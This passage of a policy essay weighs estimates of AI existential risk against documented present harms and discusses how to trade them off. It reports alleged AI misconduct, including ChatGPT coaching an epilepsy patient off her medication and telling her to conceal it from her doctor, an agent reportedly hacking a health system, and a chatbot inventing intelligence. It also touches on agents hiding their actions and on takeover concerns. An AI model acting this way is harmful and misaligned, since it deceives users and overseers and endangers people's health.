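People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the number of steps grows. Six steps at 98 per cent multiply to 89 per cent, but six at 90 per cent multiply to 53 per cent. This habit usually makes the result too low. But if the right probability for one step is 0.1 per cent and a cautious person writes 10 per cent, the result will be a hundred times too high. Carlsmith checked his answer with a three-premise version of the argument and again got about 5 per cent, but the check wasn't independent, because he had adjusted his numbers to make the two agree.

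The estimate is too low for existential risk as a whole because it omits some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking that don't fit all six premises. He left out misuse and other forms of misalignment altogether, and his estimate doesn't cover gradual disempowerment by AI that does what its owners ask.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint that Carlsmith asks whether a particular chain of events will lead to disaster, rather than what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely. The second question draws attention to the many ways to fail and tends to produce higher estimates of the risk. But listing many requirements for any outcome, good or bad, can make that outcome seem less likely than it is.

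### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, have argued that estimates of existential risk such as these are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down because it has records of thousands of similar houses, but there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence.

Forecasters can't earn a good track record on this question. Suppose one says there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next decade and another says 10 per cent. If the decade passes safely, that outcome favours the first forecast by only 99 to 90, which is almost no evidence. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to AI or to the distant future.

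Many of the best-known figures also come from people with unusual views. In 2026, Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies, among them Irving and Neel Nanda, who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviewers found people through their own contacts and admitted that safety staff were overrepresented. Carlsmith similarly admits that most people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for worrying about it.

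*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, attacks the practice of putting a probability on AI catastrophe. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims by environmentalists, and say they have no special expertise in AI. They want people to examine how a disaster could actually happen and the assumptions behind figures that only look precise. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if humanity survived.

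Both points are sensible, and the institute's question about a tenth of humanity partly addresses the second. But anyone who has studied a path still has to judge how seriously to take it, and words like "plausible" or "far-fetched" can cover a wider range of opinion than figures like 5 or 10 per cent.

### What a refusal to estimate implies

At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control them. Menin called the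 answer "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press report on KSAT's website.

Dwyer is reasonable to admit that she doesn't know, but her answer doesn't avoid the question. If OpenAI considers a 1 per cent risk unacceptable and trains a model anyway, it is acting as though the risk from that model is below 1 per cent. Carlsmith says more generally that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. A politician who dismisses the danger is making such a bet, and so is one who wants to ban superintelligence, even if neither has a number in mind.

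A person's choice about precautions implies only a rough limit on the probability they assign to catastrophe. The choice also depends on how burdensome they think the precautions would be and how bad the outcome would be, so two people who assign the same probability can choose differently. A decision isn't neutral just because the person refuses to quantify the risk, though adding a percentage wouldn't by itself make it well informed.

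Low figures need defending as much as high ones. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that Carlsmith's 5 per cent implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed high to that reader. LeCun's figure is harder to defend, because it would require Carlsmith's original product to be more than 500 times too high and every omitted route to add almost nothing. If Carlsmith's route were the only one, Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent would require all six premises to be nearly certain, including the claim that people never regain control.

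Bloomberg, as relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr, says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next-best answer is "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high. Much the same is true of existential catastrophe in general. The evidence is too weak to show that the chance is 5 per cent rather than 15, or even that it lies between them, but it gives no good reason to treat the chance as zero.

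## What harm is AI doing now?

Unlike a future catastrophe, present harms leave evidence such as court files, medical findings, payrolls and electricity bills. This evidence often shows that someone was harmed while AI was in use, but rarely how much the AI contributed, because suicide, fraud and mistaken air strikes also happen without AI.

### Chatbots and suicide

The best-known figure on how common the problem is comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million weekly users. The figure is for people in danger who talk to the chatbot, many of whom would have been in danger anyway. Some may have sought help because of its replies. OpenAI chose the signs and measured them itself.

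Deaths are just as hard to interpret. The World Health Organization puts suicides at more than 720,000 a year, or about nine for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would have discussed their plans with it, and their families would find the conversations. But if ChatGPT raised its users' risk by only 1 per cent, it would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, and national statistics would not reveal them.

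Lawsuits give much more detail about individual deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several that blame ChatGPT for suicides and killings. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, say ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and says that, to the extent his death can be attributed to any cause, his misuse of ChatGPT contributed. Another plaintiff, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for insufficient evidence.

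In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, also sued OpenAI. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and nobody alerted them. They say a police investigation identified his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. That finding would be stronger evidence than the lawsuit's claims, because the police had nothing to gain from it, but so far it is known only through the family.

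The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because it depends partly on how many clients a few lawyers take on. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helps represent the Habibs, announced three new cases against OpenAI on a single day, and it had helped bring a group of cases in November 2025.

### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14 and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. When she learned that Amazon was eliminating her job, she prepared to look for another and worried that the drug was affecting her speech and thinking, according to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* (2026).

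Her parents' complaint, filed on 27 October 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking the drug in about 25 days. No doctor had approved the schedule. The complaint says ChatGPT also told her not to mention the change at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it.

Wan took her last dose on about 10 February and reportedly died two days later. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to the complaint, the lamotrigine in her body was at one-fifth of the minimum therapeutic level.

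California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the parents have to connect ChatGPT's replies to her death but don't have to show that it was the only cause. The court should be able to establish what ChatGPT wrote from the chat records, provided it sees whole conversations and not only the worst passages.

It will be harder to establish what Wan would have done without ChatGPT. She already wanted to take less of the drug, and OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway. The alleged advice to keep quiet weakens that argument, because a doctor who knew might have intervened. Her neurologist told the New York Times that he would not have considered taking her off lamotrigine, given her history.

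The parents must also show that stopping the drug contributed to her death. The examiner's finding doesn't settle this, since people who take their medication can die in the same way. About 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies this way each year. At that rate, the chance of dying in any particular four weeks is about 1 in 13,000, so it is unlikely that Wan died just after a four-week withdrawal by coincidence. But OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so some unlikely coincidences will happen, and those are the cases that reach lawyers. The low drug level is stronger evidence for the parents, because it confirms that she had stopped, and withdrawal can bring on seizures.

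Finally, the parents have to show that OpenAI is legally responsible. They point to its published rules for its models, which let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. That is good evidence that OpenAI could have set a firmer limit on medical advice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used GPT-4o, a since-discontinued model that it removed from its consumer app the day after she died. It had not yet answered the complaint in court when the case was reported, and the allegations remain unproven.

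### Sexual deepfakes

AI's role in sexual deepfakes is much clearer, because the images would not exist without it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Almost two-thirds were in the most extreme legal category, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

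The increase has continued. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be almost triple the 2025 total.

These counts come from trained analysts who examine the material, so they are among the most reliable figures on any present harm. But they depend on where the analysts look and leave out images that offenders make and never share. Some of the victims are real children. In IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, British under-18s who had reported sexual images of themselves said the images were faked or manipulated.

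The best estimates of sexualised deepfakes of adults come from sampling. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't establish how many of the people pictured were real or had consented, so the number of deepfakes could be far lower. X has since restricted how Grok can edit pictures of people.

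### Fraud and cyberattacks

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and other colleagues. AI was essential to that fraud, but in most cases its role is smaller or unknown. A gang might use a chatbot only to correct the spelling in its emails. People reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, but that total includes crimes that didn't involve AI, and victims often can't tell whether a message or voice came from AI.

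Official claims about cyberattacks have the same problem. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no number in the remarks quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Two days later Bernie Sanders repeated the claim in the Senate but, as Yeni Şafak quotes him, left out that these were attacks reported to one British agency, which makes a count of reports sound like a count of all attacks.

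Burnham's comparison could describe a small increase or a large one, depending on how many attacks AI had already been assisting. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of every kind in the year to August 2026, or about 153 a month, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). If AI had assisted one attack in 100, there would have been about nine AI-assisted attacks in six months, and ten in November would make Burnham's statement true. If AI had assisted one in five, the statement would be true only if there were more than 180 in November, which is more than the usual monthly total for all attacks. Reports may also have risen partly because victims had become quicker to suspect AI.

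Other evidence suggests that Burnham was right about the direction. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software, much of it designed for testing defences, that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The software found no new kinds of weakness, but it searched faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than people could. The NCSC said that basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so neglect by the victims also explains part of the harm.

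The attack that prompted Burnham's remarks hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. The department took online services down, but payments continued. Because of the attack's speed and nature, the government believes AI tools enabled it. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, the government hasn't explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, or which agency made the assessment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) sensibly warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

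Sanders also said that, according to Australia's prime minister, an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's health system. In Yeni Şafak's report of the speech, Sanders did not say what the agent accessed or whether any patient was harmed. An intrusion by an agent that nobody told to attack is a different problem from criminals using AI, so the two should be counted separately.

### Wrong and biased decisions

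Nobody counts the loans, jobs and benefits that people lose through automated mistakes, and most of those people never learn that a computer was involved. The best evidence comes from researchers who gained access to a system's records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used such records to examine software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

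Here the researchers could identify the cause. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness, but hospitals spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. The software predicted costs well, so the problem was its designers' choice of what to predict.

Responsibility is more divided when people act on a wrong result. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Facial recognition had wrongly matched him to a blurred image from a shop's camera, and a security contractor who had seen only the video had then picked his photograph from a set. The software made the first mistake, but the police treated the contractor's weak identification as confirmation. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. There are probably others, because police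 often don't disclose that they used the software.

### Lost work

In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, compared with 13 per cent in the first version of the research a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement among workers overall.

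The 19 per cent is a difference between groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of young people's jobs. Suppose two groups each start with 100 workers. If the exposed group falls to 89 while the other grows to 110, the gap is 19 per cent. The gap is also about 19 per cent if the exposed group stays at 100 and the other grows to 123, even though no exposed job has disappeared. Young people who would otherwise have been hired may still be worse off, but a count of redundancies would not include them.

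Studies of the whole labour market have found much smaller effects. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption to American employment since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. These results are compatible with the Stanford finding, because workers under 26 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and harm to them would barely change a national average. Both studies predate the agents of 2026.

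Remote work could also explain the gap. Many of the jobs AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that junior engineers depended on this most. A company whose staff work from home might therefore prefer experienced recruits even if it didn't use AI.

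In 2025, the Stanford researchers left out occupations that people can do remotely, and the decline remained. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of it. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could also have contributed. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but evidence of general job losses is still lacking.

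### Military targeting and surveillance

Armies publish almost nothing about how often AI contributes to mistaken attacks, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and their anonymous sources. Israeli officers, for example, described approving targets in about 20 seconds. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) collects other examples, including a Bloomberg report on the American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. According to Bloomberg, staff used an AI tool called Maven to cut target selection from hours to minutes and assumed that the tool would catch errors.

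Jacobin calls AI "directly responsible" for such deaths, which goes further than its evidence supports. Officers decided to skip the checks, and slower human targeting has also killed schoolchildren. But militaries buy these tools partly for their speed, so the makers can't treat careless use as a complete surprise.

The article also describes a near miss, first reported by CNN. In spring 2026 an American analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials discovered the error.

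There is even less evidence on weapons that choose their own targets. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating this way.

Leaked Chinese documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 describe a surveillance system in Xinjiang that combined data on residents and flagged people as suspicious. In one week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. The decision to detain people was political, and China could have built camps without the software, but the software made it possible to examine a whole population and flag thousands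 of people in a week.

### Electricity and water

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and projects that this will more than double by 2030. These are solid estimates, but they include the electricity used for email, video and banking. AI's share is smaller and less certain, though AI accounts for much of the growth.

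Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023. That is a tiny part of national water use, but a large site can strain supplies in a dry county. Where data centres compete for limited generating capacity, households may also pay more for electricity, even if they never use AI.

### Why nobody has a total

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects reports of harm, mostly from the press. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents there in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both sources help researchers find cases, but their counts rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the amount of harm stays the same. They also miss harms that journalists never hear about. The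 number of incidents doesn't measure how much people have suffered, because one incident may be a single wrongful arrest and another a system that affected thousands of people.

Companies have better data but choose what to release. Google disclosed in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. The figure was useful but left out the energy used to train the model and to generate images and video. OpenAI's estimate of how common suicidal conversations are had no comparison group, and outsiders couldn't check it.

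Small harms spread over many people are the most likely to go unrecorded. If an automated system wrongly costs a million people £20 each, they lose £20 million between them, but few will hire a lawyer or call a newspaper. Even with perfect records, calculating a single total would require deciding how to compare a death with a lost job or a faked photograph. The same harm can also appear in several counts, as when a suicide leads to a lawsuit, a news story and a database entry.

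### Where the harms come from

Sorting present harms by their source is more useful, because better technology affects each source differently. Some harms come from systems that fail to do what their users want, some from people who misuse systems that work well, and some from systems that do what their owners intend but harm other people.

| Harm | Main source | What better models are likely to change |
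|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice from chatbots | Failure | Fewer bad answers, but more people who rely on them |
| Wrongful arrests and biased refusals | Failure, or a badly chosen target | Fewer mistakes per decision, but more automated decisions |
| Mistaken military strikes | Failure, with poor human checks | Fewer mistakes per target, but possibly many more targets |
| Sexual deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks | Misuse | More harm, unless defences improve faster |
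| Lost work | Works as its owner intends | More harm to workers whom AI can replace |
| Surveillance | Works as its owner intends | More people watched at less cost |
| Electricity and water use | Works as its owner intends | More use, unless efficiency grows faster than demand |

More accurate systems won't necessarily make fewer errors overall. If a system's error rate halves while people use it four times as often, the number of errors doubles. A chatbot that gives better medical advice will also be more convincing when it is wrong.

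Misuse should grow more predictably. The NCSC expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on essential British services by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Attackers' AI tools are easy to detect now, but the agency warns that later ones may be built for stealth. Defenders will have better models too, but David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

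Harms from systems that work as intended may grow most steadily, because there is no fault for engineers to fix. An employer who can replace junior staff with an agent will replace more of them when the agent improves. A more accurate version of the Xinjiang system would have found more of the people the police wanted to detain.

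## How should a possible catastrophe be weighed against present harms?

A legislator with money for one programme may have to choose between helping people whom AI has already harmed and lowering the chance of a catastrophe that may never happen. Economists usually multiply each loss by its probability and compare the results. Others want a wide margin of safety whenever a loss would be total. Still others think that people who are suffering now, or who have been wronged, have a claim that no such calculation can override. So two people can agree on every fact about AI and still choose different programmes.

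### Expected value

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

A measure that removes a hundredth of this risk lowers it from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent and saves 82,000 lives in expectation. It would almost certainly save nobody, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everybody. By this method, it is better than an equally expensive programme that is certain to save 50,000 people.

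The method counts every life equally, and governments already use it for road safety and pollution. If people will pay $700 on average to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 of them would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. About 3,300 of the 82,000 lives would be American, so at $7 million each the measure would be worth about $23 billion to the United States alone.

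But the result depends on assuming that the measure removes a hundredth of the risk. If it removes a tenth, it saves 820,000 lives, and if it removes a ten-thousandth, it saves 820. If it makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, for instance by driving research into secret laboratories, it leads to more deaths. Researchers have surveyed opinion on the size of the risk, but there is hardly any evidence on how much a particular law would change that risk.

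The most careful calculation has the same gap. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, they value that reduction at $646 billion, with about 80 per cent of the benefit going to Americans alive today.

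They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely. But on the same cautious assumptions, the package isn't worth its cost if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points, and nobody can measure the difference between 0.06 and 0.1.

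Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, recommends a far larger figure, 15.8 per cent of national income every year. He assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade and that spending could remove half of it. His figure looks too high even if a life is worth $10 million, the value he uses. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 per American, but in his model it would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000.

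His tests of the model are more useful than the headline figure. The best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if money is a fifth as effective as he assumes. It was also zero in a third of his 10 million simulations. That share should be higher if the model overstates the benefits. However, a measure that buys more safety per dollar than he assumes could be worth funding even if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

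Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether society should develop such powerful AI at all. They calculate that even if it raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, society should go ahead only if the one-off extinction risk were below 0.28 per cent. They also find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid a risk as low as Yann LeCun's estimate. However, this second result assumes that the sacrifice would eliminate the risk entirely, which no known measure can do.

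All these sums also leave out a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. To include it, someone would have to decide how many deaths would be equally bad, and people who value political freedom differently will give very different answers.

### Precaution

Someone who takes a precautionary approach will accept some cost to stay well away from an enormous and permanent loss, even without a precise probability. Critics of precautionary AI regulation often rely on the work of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. But according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Sunstein accepts "a large margin of safety" for potential catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can calculate, as long as regulators choose the cheapest way of achieving it.

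The main argument for precaution is that extinction would be irreversible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contrasts AI with a new drug, whose side effects affect only the people who take it. It argues that developers should go slowly until the existential risk is negligible, and suggests a limit such as 0.001 per cent per century. At today's population, even that limit would allow 82,000 expected deaths per century.

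Physicists had a similar argument about whether collider experiments could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a limit on acceptable risk far below one in a quadrillion per year, more than 100 million times stricter than the one suggested for AI. It grants that this may be too strict because the experiments have benefits, but adds that benefits can only make a risk worth taking, not negligible. So people who agree on precaution can still disagree enormously about how much safety is enough.

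### People who are already harmed

The measure in the example would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Hardly anyone would notice, and no one could identify the 82,000 people it is expected to save. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a faked sexual image of her has much more at stake in whether a regulator acts this week. Many people think she should come first, just as they would spend a fortune to rescue one trapped miner even if spending it on safety equipment would save more lives. Helping her also has a practical advantage, because officials can check whether the image came down.

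People who would die in a future catastrophe are as real as people harmed today, even though nobody can name them yet. A preference for visible victims already leads governments to neglect prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, cite a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparedness at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward spending on relief but not on preparedness.

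Justice gives a separate reason to help people who have been harmed. Detroit's police owed Robert Williams a remedy for his wrongful arrest even if spending the same money on vaccines would have saved more lives. That duty falls mainly on whoever did the wrong, so justice is a better argument for making companies and police forces pay than for spending a general health budget on their victims. Justice also counts against risking an AI catastrophe, because most of the people who would die have no say in whether companies take the risk and no share in the profits.

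### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when the stakes are high enough. In a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he is given five dollars. In Nick Bostrom's later version, as retold in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), the stranger claims magical powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. Suppose Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is telling the truth. The offer is then worth 1,000 days in expectation, so to maximize expected value he should hand over the wallet. The story doesn't need the infinite reward of Pascal's original wager, because the stranger can always promise more.

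Solving this by ignoring very small probabilities creates another problem. Suppose you could make a series of swaps, each making a reward ten times larger and 1 per cent less likely. Each swap looks worthwhile. But after 1,000 of them, a certain reward has become a gigantic one with a chance of about 1 in 23,000, and further swaps can make the chance as small as you like. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove that every theory must do one of three unpleasant things: recommend such gambles, turn down huge gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

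People who work on existential risk reply that they aren't asking anyone to act on tiny probabilities. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says critics wrongly apply the term to any case with high stakes. It compares work on AI safety to voting, which can be worthwhile even though one vote rarely decides an election. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, 5 and 10 per cent, are far higher than one in a quadrillion.

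That is a good answer about the size of the risk, but a measure may still change the risk by only a tiny amount. The reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the example is still fairly ordinary, since it is only ten times smaller than those American agencies typically value. A charity's claim that a £100 donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be much closer to the stranger's promise, because no evidence could show whether the donation lowered the risk, slightly raised it or had no effect.

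### Guesses, emergency powers and lost benefits

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers can't be caught in practice. They imagine one who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than someone who reported the true figures. They also argue that a government must be able to justify limits on people's freedom, especially limits that burden some people more than others, such as those who rely on openly released models, and that a guessed probability can't justify them.

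The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that extreme scenarios have diverted time and attention from the ways people might misuse AI. However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that discussing such scenarios distracts from present harms.

These critics are right that a 5 per cent guess shouldn't automatically outweigh a counted harm just because multiplying it by the size of the catastrophe gives a bigger number. But leaving the risk out is also a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an uncertain forecast themselves when they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse.

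Precautions can do harm. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It argues that AI laws should be debated in public, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible, and notes that even the EU's AI Act has periodic reviews but no firm expiry date. A power to monitor every large computer could outlast the danger that justified it and help a ruler stay in office indefinitely.

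Delay does harm as well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk because it would hold back "extraordinary benefits". If a measure delays by one year a treatment that would save 100,000 people annually, more people die from the delay than the 82,000 the measure saves. The usual reply is that people can repeal a bad law but can't reverse extinction. That is a reason to give extinction extra weight, but not to ignore the delay, because patients who die waiting can't be brought back either.

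### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with people living 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would be born. Counting them, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save about a billion lives in expectation, instead of the 82,000 it would save counting only people alive today. Even a reduction of one in a billion would save about 100,000 lives in expectation.

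Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many longtermists accept calculations like these. Shulman and Thornley are particularly concerned about extinction, but they think this argument would justify too much. A government that took it literally could cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents were trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley would rather have governments count benefits to living people, plus whatever those people choose to pay for the sake of the future. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually for refuges, though a shelter might offer little protection from a superintelligence searching for its occupants.

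Many people reject the larger sum because they think no one is harmed by never being born. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but doesn't harm those who would have been born later. Others doubt that anyone can predict whether lives in a million years will be good, or whether a law passed today will still affect them. People can also care about humanity's survival without counting possible people, for example because extinction would waste what earlier generations built.

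Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers told them future life would be much better than today's. The longtermist case for prioritising AI catastrophe also depends on the risk being real and reducible. Thorstad points out that doubts about AI catastrophe weaken the broader case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

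### When the two concerns compete

Preventing a catastrophe and addressing today's harms need not seriously compete for money at present. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance, or about $3 a year per American. A rich country could spend that and still compensate people AI has already harmed. But at the level of spending Jones recommends, AI safety would compete with schools, hospitals and nearly everything else.

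Legislative time is scarcer. The House had few working days left before the 2026 elections, and it could not have spent the same day on both a kill switch and deepfakes. Whether the two kinds of work compete for regulators' staff depends on the skills they need. A caseworker who helps fraud victims probably couldn't test whether an agent hides its actions, so moving her to that job would achieve little. But an engineer who could run that test could also check why a benefits system rejects so many people, so both teams will want to hire him.

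Sometimes the conflict is technical, because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, studied the effects of training a model to defer to human authority. Their results suggest that such training lowers the existential risk but makes it easier for a user to talk the model into unsafe behaviour. An agent that never resists its owner will accept being switched off, but it may also help the owner blackmail a neighbour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a related division among researchers. Those who fear a takeover worry about very competent systems, while many who study social harms worry about incompetent ones, such as biased medical software. Making that software more accurate would help patients but would not help contain a capable agent.

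Other measures address both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors suggest requiring AI systems to disclose information about themselves honestly. If AI systems had to identify themselves on the telephone, pensioners would have some protection from scams that use cloned voices, and an agent would find it harder to recruit helpers who thought they were working for a person. Criminals and misaligned agents would try to break the rule, so it would work only if developers built the disclosure into their systems and made it hard for users to remove.

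### A procedure for someone who is unsure

Someone who can't decide whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 per cent can still sort many proposals:

1. Leave AI catastrophe out and ask whether the measure is worth its cost anyway. If it is, and it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, support it.
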